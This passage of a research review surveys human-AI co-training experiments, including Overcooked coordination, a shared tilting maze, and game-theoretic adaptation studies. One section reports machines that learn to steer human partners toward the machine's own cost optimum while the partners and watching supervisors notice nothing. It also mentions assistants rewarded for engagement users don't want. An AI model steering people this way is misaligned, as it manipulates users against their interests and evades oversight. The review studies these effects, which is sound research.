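Carroll and colleagues also recruited 60 people online and paired each person with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The human-aware agent scored higher than the other two in three kitchens and about the same as the better one in the remaining two. Overall, it scored higher than the agents trained by self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01).

These results exclude 41 games. Some ended early or had an inactive player, and in many others the player seemed to be testing the agent or deliberately obstructing it. When Carroll and colleagues put the uncooperative games back, the advantage over self-play narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .06), while the advantage over population training remained. Excluding these games is defensible because the players were not trying to cooperate, but the statistical significance of the advantage over self-play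 depends on it.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap was smaller with real people because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agents always carried a finished soup along the same route, even when a person was standing in it. People learned this and moved aside. The cloned models could not adapt in this way, so the simulation probably overstated how much a rigid partner hurts performance. The human-aware agent gained less from people's flexibility because it required less adjustment from them and had trained with a partner that never adapted.

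### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation for their results. A cloned human acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with it encounters a wider range of situations. The agent might then do better with people because fewer situations are new to it, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely, partly because the planner could handle any situation and still did badly.

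Later work supports the rival explanation. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) added situations to training that an agent might meet with an unknown partner. They found that most failures with new partners in Overcooked come from poor coverage of such situations, and concluded that the game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. An agent that has only used the top pot, for example, may fail with a soup in the bottom one through lack of practice, without following any private convention. A low score with a stranger in the original game is therefore weak evidence of such a convention. Their paper, *OvercookedV2*, introduces a new version of the game in which wide coverage is not enough.

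Carroll and colleagues also wondered whether training an agent in arbitrary kitchens would force it to learn more general ways of cooperating. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. In one task, two agents had to meet at either of two goals. Self-play agents trained on many goal positions did well with new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners.

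Their Overcooked agents, trained by self-play in a wide variety of generated kitchens, also adopted conflicting conventions. In one corner of Coordination Ring, some agents holding an onion moved up and others moved right, which sent them around the loop in opposite directions. Training in many kitchens prepares an agent for surprises, but it does not settle whether to go clockwise or anticlockwise when both work equally well. The drinks game had the same problem with equally good codes, but in Overcooked anyone watching can see which direction an agent has chosen.

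The disagreement can also be useful. Zhang and colleagues froze six of these agents and earlier versions of them, then trained a new agent with the whole group. In games with 73 people in two kitchens, the new agent scored higher than a self-play agent trained across many kitchens, and players rated it more adaptable.

### The size of the gap in 2026

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports both scores for self-play agents in six tasks, with ten runs of each. Five are the Overcooked kitchens. In the sixth, Multi-Destination Spread, four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to cover four different goals.

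| Task | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Share kept with new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 5% |
| Multi-Destination Spread | 990 | 77 | 8% |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 14% |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 20% |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 74% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | almost 100% |

In Coordination Ring, the agents made about 14 soups with their training partners but only 2 with unfamiliar ones. Multi-Destination Spread has 24 ways to assign four agents to four goals, and agents from different runs scored less than a team would get for keeping a single goal covered. Scores did not drop in Asymmetric Advantages, probably because each cook can work largely alone. In the same kitchen, however, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents wait at the wrong pot for a human partner. The two studies used different versions of the software,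 so the comparison is loose, but it agrees with the Hanabi result that agents can work well together and still work poorly with people.

An agent can have a small gap between its scores with familiar and new partners because it scores poorly with both. In Forced Coordination, a population method that rewards varied behaviour scored 38 with its own partners and 43 with new ones, a gap of only 5 points. Self-play across several kitchens scored higher there, with 112 for familiar partners and 81 for new ones, and in Coordination Ring it scored 203 and 175. Compared with self-play in a single kitchen, training across several lowered scores with familiar partners by 88 points in Forced Coordination and 84 in Coordination Ring, but raised scores with new partners by 71 and 134.

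Kang and colleagues offer their own remedy, which they call state blocking. During training, they pick a situation in the game, such as a cook standing on a certain square, and penalise a group of partner agents for coming near it. The partners have to find another way to do the job. If $R$ is the normal reward, $\tilde{s}$ the blocked state and $\alpha$ the size of the penalty, the simplest version gives the partners

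$$\tilde{R} = R - \alpha \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{the next state is } \tilde{s}],$$

where the last term is 1 if they enter the blocked state and 0 otherwise. In practice the penalty grows as they get closer. Some states are essential to the task, such as the one where a cook picks up a plate, and blocking them would only produce useless partners. The method therefore estimates how much reward each block costs and chooses the costly ones less often as training proceeds. The main agent earns the normal reward and does not know which state is blocked. It practises with these partners half of the time and with copies of itself the other half.

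With this training, cross-play scores rose from 77 to 957 in Multi-Destination Spread, from 41 to 316 in Coordination Ring and from 10 to 160 in Forced Coordination. Kang and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each task, which probably raised these scores somewhat. In Counter Circuit, they also tested the method with parts removed. The full version scored 168 in cross-play, compared with 38 without the blocked partners and 69 without the copies of itself. All of these partners were learning alongside the main agent, so the ordinary self-play agents were hurt more by the narrow range of their partners' behaviour than by both sides learning at once.

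Forty people then played 60-second games with agents from seven methods in all five kitchens, without knowing which method each agent came from. The state-blocking agent had the highest score in every kitchen and the fewest collisions per delivery, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents.

Other recent studies also found large gaps. In the salad kitchen of Biswas and colleagues, success fell from 100 per cent with familiar partners to 18.75 per cent with new ones. Most such figures come from running one program with different random seeds, but agents built by different people would differ in more than that. Wolski and colleagues tested whether this matters by varying details of the program, such as the learning rate schedule and the number of network layers. In a cooperative card-style game called Yokai, agents from the same version of the program averaged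 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. However, they tested only the relabelling method of Hu and colleagues, which is meant to prevent arbitrary codes. Ordinary self-play might be more sensitive to such details.

### From programs to people

These experiments are strong evidence that joint training can fit agents to their partners, but weaker evidence that the resulting strategies are opaque, since many of the failures involved visible habits or unfamiliar situations. None of the experiments included a person during training. People either supplied recordings beforehand or played with the finished agent afterwards, so the results apply to live co-training only by analogy, and the analogy is loose in several places.

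In cross-play, neither partner normally adapts to the other, but a person who takes over from Ana can. The players in Cramped Room learned to step around a stubborn agent within a short game, so a visible habit harms teamwork much less than the cross-play scores suggest. Adapting helps less with a code like the Hanabi hints, because the newcomer has to work out what a signal means before a few mistakes end the game.

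Training with live partners also involves far less practice than self-play. Kang and colleagues trained their self-play agents for 30 million time steps, which would take a person making one move per second almost a year without sleep. Agents trained with people may have too little time to develop an elaborate code. But the students in Bruner and colleagues' signalling games settled on a simple code after only a few dozen rounds, so a short training period does not rule out private conventions.

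Swapping partners would be a good way to measure how strongly a person's existing habits pull a learning agent towards conventions that strangers can use. Researchers could train one agent with Ana, another with Ben and more with other people, then pair each agent with someone it hadn't trained with. If scores stayed about the same, the private conventions would be few or easy to pick up. A collapse in scores would be direct evidence that the warning applies to live co-training.

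## What happened when agents learned live with real people?

*Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Shafti, Tjomsland and colleagues, 2020) reports a partial version of that swap. The researchers trained an agent with one person at a time, then had people play with agents that had learned with somebody else. The experiment is small, but it is the most direct evidence on live co-training, because the person and the agent learned during the same games before the pairings were changed.

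### A maze with two drivers

The game is a tilting maze. A robot arm holds a square tray with a ball on it, and the ball has to pass through a gap in a barrier and reach a hole near one corner. The person tilts a small handheld tray, and the robot copies that tilt along one axis. The agent controls the other axis. Neither can solve the maze alone, and they exchange no messages.

The agent chooses a tilting speed five times a second. It loses one point per step and gains ten when the ball reaches the hole. A game lasts at most 200 steps, or 40 seconds. The team's score is 200 minus the number of steps it used, or zero if time runs out.

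In a pilot, ten people each trained an agent from scratch for 15 games. They then played ten test games with the agent and ten with one of the system's designers, who took over the agent's axis. Five people showed no significant difference between the two partners. The other five did worse with the agent. They had reached the hole at most once in their first 500 steps, so their agents had almost no successes to learn from.

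The pilot seems to have been published twice. *Human-Robot Collaboration via Deep Reinforcement Learning of Real-World Interactions* (Tjomsland, Shafti and Faisal, 2019) reports the same number of people, the same amount of training and the same five successful participants, labelled S1, S4, S5, S6 and S7. Neither paper mentions the overlap, and the agent has six inputs in one and eight in the other, but two separate experiments are unlikely to match this closely. The ten people should therefore be counted only once.

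In the main experiment, seven new participants all started with the same partly trained agent, which had learned from eight games with the designer. Each person played 80 games with their agent, which updated its policy after every game. The researchers then froze the agents. Each participant played ten games with their own agent, ten with each of four others in random order, and ten more with their own. Three of the other agents had trained with pilot participants S1, S5 and S7, and the fourth had trained with the designer for 160 games. The participants did not know that their own agent was among those being tested.

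Three people played consistently well with their own agents and also did well with the designer's agent, but their scores with S1's agent were erratic and significantly lower than with their own. Three others had middling or poor results with their own agents and did better with S1's. One of these three had almost no success with their own agent but, with S7's, matched the best performance of any participant with any agent. The seventh person had middling results with their own agent.

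The stronger players were mediocre with S1's agent, while the weaker ones scored average to high. If the agents had differed only in quality, the stronger players should have done better with this agent too. The result is the study's best evidence that the fit between a person and an agent mattered, as well as the skill of each.

### What seven participants can show

Shafti and colleagues explain the fit by how similarly the agents behave. They gave every agent the same 1,265,625 combinations of ball and tray positions and speeds, recorded how it would tilt the tray in each, and calculated how closely their choices correlated. People tended to score higher with agents that behaved like their own. The designer's agent, for example, was most similar to the agents of the three strongest participants, who also did best with it. On this view, an agent comes to represent the way its human partner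 plays.

Similarity cannot be the whole explanation, because an agent is perfectly similar to itself, yet three people did better with somebody else's agent than with their own. The shared starting agent was already good around the barrier but clumsy near the hole. The researchers' maps of policy changes show that two of the strong participants' agents changed most near the hole, while two of the weak participants' agents changed most around the barrier, where there was little to fix. This pattern looks like poor learning, which can be explained without a private convention.

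Part of the similarity may also come from a common origin, since every participant's agent began as one the designer had trained. And people may have done worse with unfamiliar agents because they lacked practice with them, having played 80 games with their own agent and none with the others.

The experiment shows that within an hour of joint practice, an agent can come to suit one person better than another, but a person can also end up with an agent that serves them worse than one trained with a stranger. Seven people are too few to tell how common either outcome is. With three successes in seven, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 10 to 82 per cent. Tjomsland and colleagues list as a limitation that an agent can solve the maze without building a personalised model of its partner, so a task that rewarded personal adjustment might produce a stronger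 effect.

### Passing on one person's practice

In *Enhancing Team Performance with Transfer Learning During Real-World Human-Robot Collaborative Learning*, Tsitos and Dagioglou (2022) tried to reuse what agents had learned in live training. There would be little point in doing so if live training made agents useful only to the person who trained them. In their task, a person and an agent steer a robot arm's laser dot from a corner of a small square to its centre, where it has to arrive slowly. The person uses three keys to control acceleration along one axis, and the agent controls the other.

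Eight people trained with an agent that learned from scratch. Another eight trained with an agent that also used an expert policy, which had learned with one of the researchers. This agent took about 70 per cent of its actions from the expert policy in the first training game, and the share fell by one percentage point with each game. Meanwhile, the agent learned its own policy from its games with the new partner.

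The group with borrowed knowledge finished in 33.7 minutes on average, and the other group in 73.1. Both groups played the same 150 games, and a game ended as soon as the team succeeded, so the time saved came from quicker wins. By the end, the teams with borrowed knowledge won almost all of their ten test games using only the agent's learned policy, while the other teams won fewer than two.

A policy learned with one person therefore helped eight strangers, which a private code would not have done. The evidence is limited because each agent kept learning with its new partner, and nobody swapped fully trained agents between partners. Tsitos and Dagioglou also note that pressing three keys leaves little room for personal style. They expect a conflict between shared knowledge and personal fit to matter more in tasks with continuous movement, such as the tilting maze.

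Early luck had a large effect here as well. One team without borrowed knowledge happened to win three of its first ten games and had 25 wins after 40, when the next best team in its group had 5. The researchers excluded it as an outlier. Luck had determined which code the learners reached in the urn simulations, but in these robot tasks it determined whether the agent learned anything useful. The problem disappeared with a skilled partner. When the researcher who had trained the expert policy played with an agent that started from nothing, their team won every test game after the opening round. A bad result after live training may therefore reflect a beginner's trouble with the controls rather than any convention.

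### Knocks and letters

In the maze, a tilt moves the ball regardless of how the partners interpret it. Two live studies, by contrast, used signals with no built-in effect, like the buttons in the drinks game.

In *Proto-communication, Social Bonding and Persuasiveness for Minimally Designed Robots* (Youssef, 2016), ten people steered a small robot around a table by knocking. The robot could move forward, back, left or right, and had to learn what each number of knocks meant. It treated another knock within two seconds as a sign that its last move was a mistake, and silence as approval. In the first trial, 27 per cent of the exchanges ended in agreement, compared with 63 per cent in the second, which used a new route.

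The codes differed from pair to pair, as expected from the drinks game, and changed over time. In each trial, seven of the ten people had a statistically reliable link between their knocks and the robot's moves, but only four had one in both trials. For one participant, one knock still meant "right" and three still meant "back", but two knocks changed from "forward" to "left". Youssef attributes such changes mainly to forgetting. People came back with new instructions, often without realising it, and some blamed the robot for the confusion. If people forget their own codes, Ana may need the card as much as Ben does.

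The second study, *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2025), is more recent and larger. It paired each of 69 people with a computer agent to sort ten pictures of notched circles into categories named A, B and C. The person saw brightness, angle and size, and the agent received brightness and colour, so neither could sort the pictures accurately alone. They took turns proposing a name for a picture, which the other accepted or rejected, for 200 proposals in all.

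One version of the agent weighed each name the person proposed against its own view of the picture. If the proposed name fitted at least as well as the current one, the agent accepted it. Otherwise, it accepted the name with a probability equal to the ratio of its fit to the current name's. A second version always accepted the person's proposals, and a third always rejected them. The researchers then scored, from 0 to 1, how closely each agent's names matched those that a model with access to both partners' information would give. The agent that weighed proposals scored 0.77, the one that always accepted scored 0.72, and the one that always rejected scored 0.47. Learning with a person clearly worked better than ignoring them. The difference between the top two scores was not statistically significant, so the experiment did not establish that negotiating names works better than adopting the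 person's.

Before scoring, Okumura and colleagues matched the letters in whatever way gave the best agreement, so a pair that called a group A could score the same as a pair that called it C. This is the relabelling symmetry of the drinks game. The scores show how well a pair pooled its information, but not whether a newcomer could use its letters.

A human partner may still make a shared language more human-like. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) compared artificial languages used by pairs of people, pairs of large language models and mixed pairs. The mixed pairs' languages were more like the human ones, with more variation than the models produced by themselves. But the resemblance is in features such as the variety and length of words, and a language can share those features even if each of its words is arbitrary.

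### An interface that starts at random

The most favourable result for live co-training comes from *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022), which studied interfaces that translate a person's signals into actions, as a prosthetic limb does. The interface starts with a random translation. As the person tries to use it, a learning program adjusts the translation without any information about the person's goal or how well they are doing.

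The program needs something to aim for, and control alone is not enough. If someone scrambles the keys of a keyboard, each key still produces exactly one letter, so the user has as much control as before. The scrambled layout and the normal one tie, like the six codes for drinks. To break the tie, Reddy and colleagues assume that people give less consistent commands when an interface is unintuitive. Their score is the mutual information between the command and its effect, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

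$$I(x_t; (s_t, s_{t+1})) = H(x_t) - H(x_t \mid s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's command, $s_t$ and $s_{t+1}$ are the states before and after it, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The score is high when the user gives varied commands that someone could work out from their effects alone.

Twelve people tested the method by using a mouse to move a cursor to a target after the interface had rotated the mouse's direction by a random angle. They tried each setting for ten short rounds before the program chose the next one. In under 30 minutes of training, the program found settings that let people reach the target much faster than random ones did. For most users, the final angle was close to 0 or 180 degrees, so the cursor moved in roughly the same direction as the mouse or the opposite one.

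Twelve separate runs could have ended at any angle, but most ended at one of two, which is what one would hope to see if human habits narrow the choice of conventions. Both conventions are easy to explain in a sentence. However, someone used to one would at first steer the wrong way with the other, and the interface had only one number to learn.

A harder test used eight numbers and one user, the first author, who played a moon-landing game with hand gestures. After 200 rounds the author usually avoided crashing and sometimes landed. Touching the index finger to the thumb fired the right thruster, and touching the ring finger to the thumb fired the left thruster and the main engine together. No gesture fired the left thruster alone, so the author alternated between these two. Few people would have guessed this scheme, although it is short enough to write down. There was more to learn and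 no familiar mapping to rely on, and the result was already more idiosyncratic than a rotated mouse.

Brain–computer interfaces, which decode a user's intentions from brain signals, take this further, since nobody starts with a habit of controlling a cursor by thought. *A theoretical framework for brain–computer interfaces* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the user and the decoder as a closed loop. The decoder guesses an intention, the user sees the result, and this feedback changes the user's next intention and the brain activity that expresses it. The signals therefore drift while the decoder is learning to read them. The framework is theoretical, and the paper presents the effect of feedback on brain activity as a hypothesis, which it proposes testing with long-term controlled training.

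Being tied to one partner is not much of a problem for such a device, because it serves one person and nobody like Ben will take over. Supervision is a harder problem. In Fu and colleagues' model, no instrument measures the user's intention directly, so a carer who sees the cursor move cannot tell from the signals whether it went where the user wanted. The supervisor in the drinks game had the same difficulty.

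### Changing places with the robot

Live training can also aim at mutual understanding from the start. In *Human-Robot Cross-Training* (Nikolaidis and Shah, 2013), 36 people worked with an industrial robot on a simple job in which the person placed screws in three positions and the robot drilled them. Some people preferred to place all the screws first, and others wanted the robot to drill each one straight away. The researchers deliberately started the robot with a policy that did not match the person's preference.

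One group trained by switching roles with the robot in a virtual workshop. When the person placed the screws, the robot recorded what the person tended to do after each of its actions. When the person did the drilling, the robot raised the reward for each action the person chose. It then calculated a new policy from the recorded tendencies and the updated rewards. The other group kept the same role throughout and rated each of the robot's actions as good, neutral or bad.

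Afterwards, the participants marked which drilling action they wanted at each stage of the job. The robot's policy matched 96 per cent of these choices in the group that had changed places and 75 per cent in the group that had given ratings. The groups then did the job with the real robot. Among the 20 people who preferred to place one screw while the robot drilled another, those who had changed places waited an average of 7.2 seconds for the robot, compared with 10.2 seconds for the rest. People sometimes waited because they were unsure what the robot would do next.

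The comparison does not isolate the effect of learning together, because a person who takes over the drilling shows the robot exactly what to do, which gives it much more information than a rating. The robot also probably did most of the adapting, since 28 of the 36 people kept their original preference. Other experiments address more directly who adapts to whom. Still, the study shows that live training can produce a strategy that the human partner recognises and endorses.

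Nikolaidis and Shah expect a robot tuned to one worker to be a poor teammate for another, because workers develop their own ways of doing manual jobs. They did not test this by swapping robots between workers. If they are right, the robot would be overfitted to one partner while still being transparent.

### Could an outsider follow these strategies?

None of the six experiments in the table tested whether an outsider could predict an agent's next move or say what a signal meant, so the second column is a judgement based on how each strategy worked. Researchers could test this by adapting the nickname test of Boyce and colleagues, showing strangers recordings of a trained pair and counting how often they guess correctly.

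| Experiment | Could an outsider follow the strategy? | Was it tied to one partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Shafti and colleagues | Probably in outline, since every tilt has a visible effect | Partly, in tests with four other agents |
| Tsitos and Dagioglou | Probably, for the same reason | Apparently not much, but nobody exchanged finished agents |
| Reddy and colleagues | Yes for the mouse, less easily for the gestures | Unknown; most mouse users ended with one of two versions |
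| Nikolaidis and Shah | Yes, it is an order of work | Probably, but untested |
| Youssef | Only after watching which knocks led to which moves | Yes, judging by the different codes |
| Okumura and colleagues | Not from the letters alone | Unknown |

The knocking robot came closest to a strategy that was both opaque and specific to one partner, but its code was a short list of numbers and directions that a patient observer could have compiled. The letters are harder to decode because the best way to sort the pictures combined colour, which only the agent could see, with angle and size, which only the person could see. Someone looking over the person's shoulder would not see the colour either, and might never find the rule behind the letters.

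The maze agent had little opportunity to develop an elaborate signaling code. It responded only to the current position and speed of the ball and tray, with no memory of earlier moves. A person could signal to it only by tilting the tray, which also moved the ball. The lack of obvious private signals in that experiment is therefore weak evidence about agents that remember a long history or share a message channel.

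### What an hour of practice buys

Tsitos and Dagioglou estimate that each person in the maze experiment played for about 36 minutes. The maximum was 80 games of 200 steps, or 16,000 steps, which would take 53 minutes at five steps a second, but successful games ended early.

Training in simulation uses far more steps. Kang and colleagues trained their self-play agents for 30 million steps, which would take 1,875 people playing 80 full games each. Carroll and colleagues needed 3 million steps to move their agent fully to a human model in Cramped Room, which would still take about 188 people. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but it explains why researchers who need millions of steps rule out live partners.

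The maze agent needed so few steps partly because its learning method could reuse old experience. In the pilot, the program made 60,000 updates from at most 3,000 steps by repeatedly going over stored moves. The agent also used a small neural network, with eight inputs, one output and two layers of 32 units. Its seven partners in the main experiment did not have to start from scratch. The objection that live training takes too long therefore does not hold for simple control tasks, but it remains strong for anything resembling Overcooked unless most of the learning happens before the person arrives.

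Live co-training also requires a new group of people for each new rule for the agent, as Okumura and colleagues note, because people would have responded differently to a different agent. With a proxy human, researchers can use one set of human recordings to train any number of agents. Okumura and colleagues' three versions took 90 recruits, each for 90 to 120 minutes, and they had to discard data from 21 who were inactive or did not follow the instructions. This helps explain why samples are often small. *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation* lists a study of another marble maze with only two participants.

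Nobody in the tilting-maze study played with another participant's agent, though testing this would have required little of them. Each person played 60 test games, 20 of them with their own agent. Ten games with each of the seven participants' agents would have come to 70 games, or at most 47 minutes. The only other requirement would have been a return visit after everyone had finished training.

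## When person and machine both learn, who adapts to whom?

Two partners who learn together don't necessarily change by the same amount. In Nikolaidis and Shah's drilling task, the robot probably did most of the adapting, while in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens, people stepped around an agent that never changed its route. This balance could strengthen or weaken the warning about co-training. A machine that learns how people respond to it might steer them towards an outcome that serves its objective better than theirs. But people can also learn from the machine, and if they can learn its strategy and teach it to others, the strategy may not stay opaque for long.

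### The slower side leads

Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied steering with a game in which each player controls one number. The person moves a cursor to set $h$, and the machine sets $m$. The person never sees $m$, only a bar whose height shows the person's cost, and tries to keep the bar as small as possible. The costs of the person and the machine are

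$$c_H = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad c_M = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

The person's cost is zero when $h = 0.1$ and $m = 0.7$, while the machine's is zero when both numbers are 0, so this is not a common-payoff game. Neither player sets both numbers.

If the machine keeps $m$ fixed, the person does best with $h = m/3 - 2/15$. If the person keeps $h$ fixed, the machine does best with $m = h$. Both conditions hold only when $h$ and $m$ are both −0.2. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing alone, and the person's cost there is 0.144.

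If the machine reacts so fast that $m$ always equals $h$, the person's cost becomes $0.4h^2 - 0.16h + 0.096$, which reaches its minimum of 0.08 at $h = 0.2$. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, because the person chooses while taking the machine's reaction into account. The machine's speed makes it the follower and cuts the person's cost by 44 per cent. The machine's cost is 0.02 in both cases.

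Twenty people played this game against a machine that moved a fixed fraction of the way towards its best reply at each update. Chasnov and colleagues tried seven fractions, from 0 to 1. People's typical choices matched the Nash equilibrium at the slowest setting and the Stackelberg equilibrium at the fastest. The result at the slowest setting is less informative than it seems, because the machine stayed at −0.2 and people only had to find the best reply to a fixed number. The shift at higher speeds is more informative. If both players had just followed the slope of their own costs, treating the other's number as fixed, speed would not have changed where they ended up, so people must have been responding to how the bar moved after the machine reacted.

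Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, found the same shift in games where at least one player controlled two numbers. They tested three versions with 30 people each and five speeds of machine adaptation. People saw their cost as the size of a circle, and that cost fell as the machine adapted faster. At a middle speed, play ended near the machine's optimum, although the machine did nothing to steer play there. This is partly a coincidence of the game's design, because the optimum lies halfway between the two equilibria. Still, a designer who picked the speed at which the machine did best would have picked this one.

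Another 30 people saw a small map around their cursor, shaded to show the cost of each nearby position if the machine stayed where it was. The map moved their choices back towards the Nash equilibrium, and at the middle speed their costs went up instead of continuing to fall. The map is accurate only if the machine doesn't react. Someone who follows it ignores the machine's reaction, and so gives up the advantage of leading.

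The comparison may be flawed because the software took 60 samples a second with the circle and 24 with the map. If the machine moved once per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it adapted less than half as fast with the map at most of the settings. Slower adaptation alone would push play towards the Nash equilibrium.

### A machine that learns how people respond

In the experiments described so far, the machine only reacted to the person's latest number. Chasnov and colleagues also tested machines that learned which rule for reacting worked best for them. One of these followed the rule $m = Lh$, starting with $L = 1$. It used a slightly different $L$ in each of two 20-second trials, compared its costs in the two, and adjusted $L$ in the direction that lowered them. It did this ten times with each of 20 people.

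In theory the rule settles at $L = 5/11$. With $m = 5h/11$, the terms in the person's cost that are proportional to $h$ cancel out, which leaves approximately

$$c_H = 0.397h^2 + 0.096.$$

The bar now grows whichever way the person moves from zero, so anyone who follows the instructions stays at zero, where the machine's cost is lowest. People's choices moved there, and by the end the machine's cost was not significantly different from its minimum. The method also worked with a different starting rule, with nine different targets, and with costs of another mathematical form.

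Learning about people does not always help the machine. In a further experiment with 20 people, it estimated how they reacted to small shifts in $m$, then adopted the rule that would be best if those reactions stayed the same, but people reacted differently to each new rule. After ten rounds, play had shifted towards a point where each side correctly anticipates the other, which is better for the person and worse for the machine. The shift was statistically significant in the players' rules for reacting, but not in the numbers they chose. The steering machine did better because it measured how well each rule worked for it after people had adapted to that rule.

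| Predicted outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gains by changing alone | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Person leads, machine follows | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each correctly anticipates the other | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine steers | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

Whether the steering harmed anyone depends on the comparison. A steered person's loss is 20 per cent higher than if the machine simply followed, but a third lower than if the machine stayed at −0.2.

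The result suggests that a human partner in live co-training may not understand the strategy they helped to make. The participants responded almost perfectly to the machine without needing to know its rule. A supervisor looking at the screen would have seen someone doing well at the task. Chasnov and colleagues point out that a person who reasoned about the machine's rule could counter it, and that the machine could then reason one step further, but they did not see this happen.

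The game lasted less than 15 minutes, so its results support only limited conclusions. Participants controlled one number, worked toward a goal someone else had set, and had no reason to suspect or resist their partner. People who can watch what a machine does, or stop working with it, are harder to steer.

### When steering only coordinates

Nearly the same technique can work entirely in the person's favour. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave the two players a single shared cost that only the person could see, as in an assistance game. In the simplest version, the machine alternates between two kinds of trial. It first holds its number still and records where the person settles. It then lets its number move one for one with the person's, so that the person can drag it towards a lower cost, and uses the resulting number as its next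 guess. If people respond perfectly, the error in the machine's number halves with every round after the first. Eighty people played this version, with the machine starting from eight different wrong guesses, and 60 more played versions with extra numbers to control. In every version, the machine's guesses closed in on the person's optimum within ten rounds, although it never measured the cost.

Both machines probed people with pairs of trials and changed their behaviour in response. The harm came from the machine having a different goal from the person's. When the two share a payoff, the machine gains nothing by drawing the person away from the best joint outcome. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) describes how a robot can influence a person when they share a payoff. People often start with a wrong idea of what a robot can do, so the robot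 may choose actions that reveal its abilities, and people adjust their behaviour accordingly.

This kind of mutual adaptation can settle quickly. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), a robot assisted people's wrist movements while estimating what they were trying to minimise. For a representative participant, the estimates levelled off in about 20 seconds.

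A bad result for the person does not prove that the machine steered them to it. Three people in the maze experiment ended up with an agent that served them worse than a stranger's agent did, even though it shared their goal. Two people can also miss a good joint outcome. *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (Braun, Ortega and Wolpert, 2009) tested people on a physical version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Pairs mostly ended at the Nash equilibrium, where both defect. When one person played both roles, one with each hand, they found the cooperative solution. *Bounded rational response equilibria in human sensorimotor interactions* (Lindig-León, Schmid and Braun, 2021) also found mostly mutual defection, though players departed from it more often when they lost less by doing so.

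A shared payoff doesn't determine whose convention the pair adopts. In the drinks game, an assistant that adapts slowly would keep whatever code its random starting point favored, and Ana would have to learn it. If the assistant adapted quickly, it would follow Ana, and if the buttons had pictures, Ben could then use the pair's code without being taught. The experiments with numbers did not test this, because those games contain no arbitrary signals, but they suggest that an assistant should adapt faster than its user for the user's habits to shape the result. The theorem of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues likewise involves a human who seldom changes plans and an assistant that adapts to them.

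The condition of a shared payoff is also easy to break. If a designer rewards an assistant partly for something the user doesn't want, such as longer conversations, the assistant has a goal the user doesn't share. This problem also arises with chatbots.

### Passing on a machine's discovery

People can also adapt to a machine by deliberately copying it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strategy that people almost never find on their own would survive once a machine had shown it to them.

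The 1,155 participants solved puzzles in which a player makes ten moves through a network of 12 positions. Each link between positions is worth between −50 and 400 points, and the player sees only the links leading out of the current position. A cautious player can keep taking links worth 200 and score up to 2,000. Reaching the links worth 400 requires at least three losses of 50, so the best strategy scores 2,650 (seven gains of 400, minus 150). A reinforcement learning program found this strategy in about five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks.

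The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations were entirely human. In the other 15, three of the eight players in the first generation were trained programs, and all players in later generations were human. Each participant after the first generation saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. They knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. For each of four networks, they watched the chosen player's solution, repeated it, and then tried the network alone. They then solved four new networks, and these solutions became the demonstrations for the next generation.

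Of the 600 people in the all-human populations, one discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person. In 9 of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every generation after the machines had gone. The other six populations learned it and then lost it. In the generation that could copy the machines directly, people in mixed populations scored about 405 points more than those in all-human ones. Three generations later, the difference was still about 229 points.

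Many participants understood what they were doing. When the researchers asked them to describe their approach, 30 to 50 per cent of those in the mixed populations, depending on the generation, mentioned accepting losses on purpose. Later players never saw these descriptions, so the strategy spread through demonstrations alone. People also could not have succeeded by memorising a route, because every network was new.

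Here only the people adapted, because the machines' policies were fixed. About 87 per cent of participants chose the highest scorer available as their teacher, and by the last generation of the mixed populations, everyone's chain of teachers led back to a machine. This was good for them because the score measured what they wanted. Choosing teachers by score would also spread a strategy that scored well for a reason the people copying it would have objected to.

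The researchers had also chosen a task in which copying was likely to work. In pilot experiments, people found the easy strategies without help and could not learn the ones that needed long, exact sequences of moves. For the final version, the researchers left out the roughly 9 per cent of networks where a cautious player would have outscored one who sought losses. The experiment therefore shows that a machine's discovery can become established among people, but not how many discoveries would. In simulations by Brinkmann and colleagues, good strategies disappeared when they were hard to pass on or when noisy scores hid their advantage.

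### Grandmasters and AlphaZero

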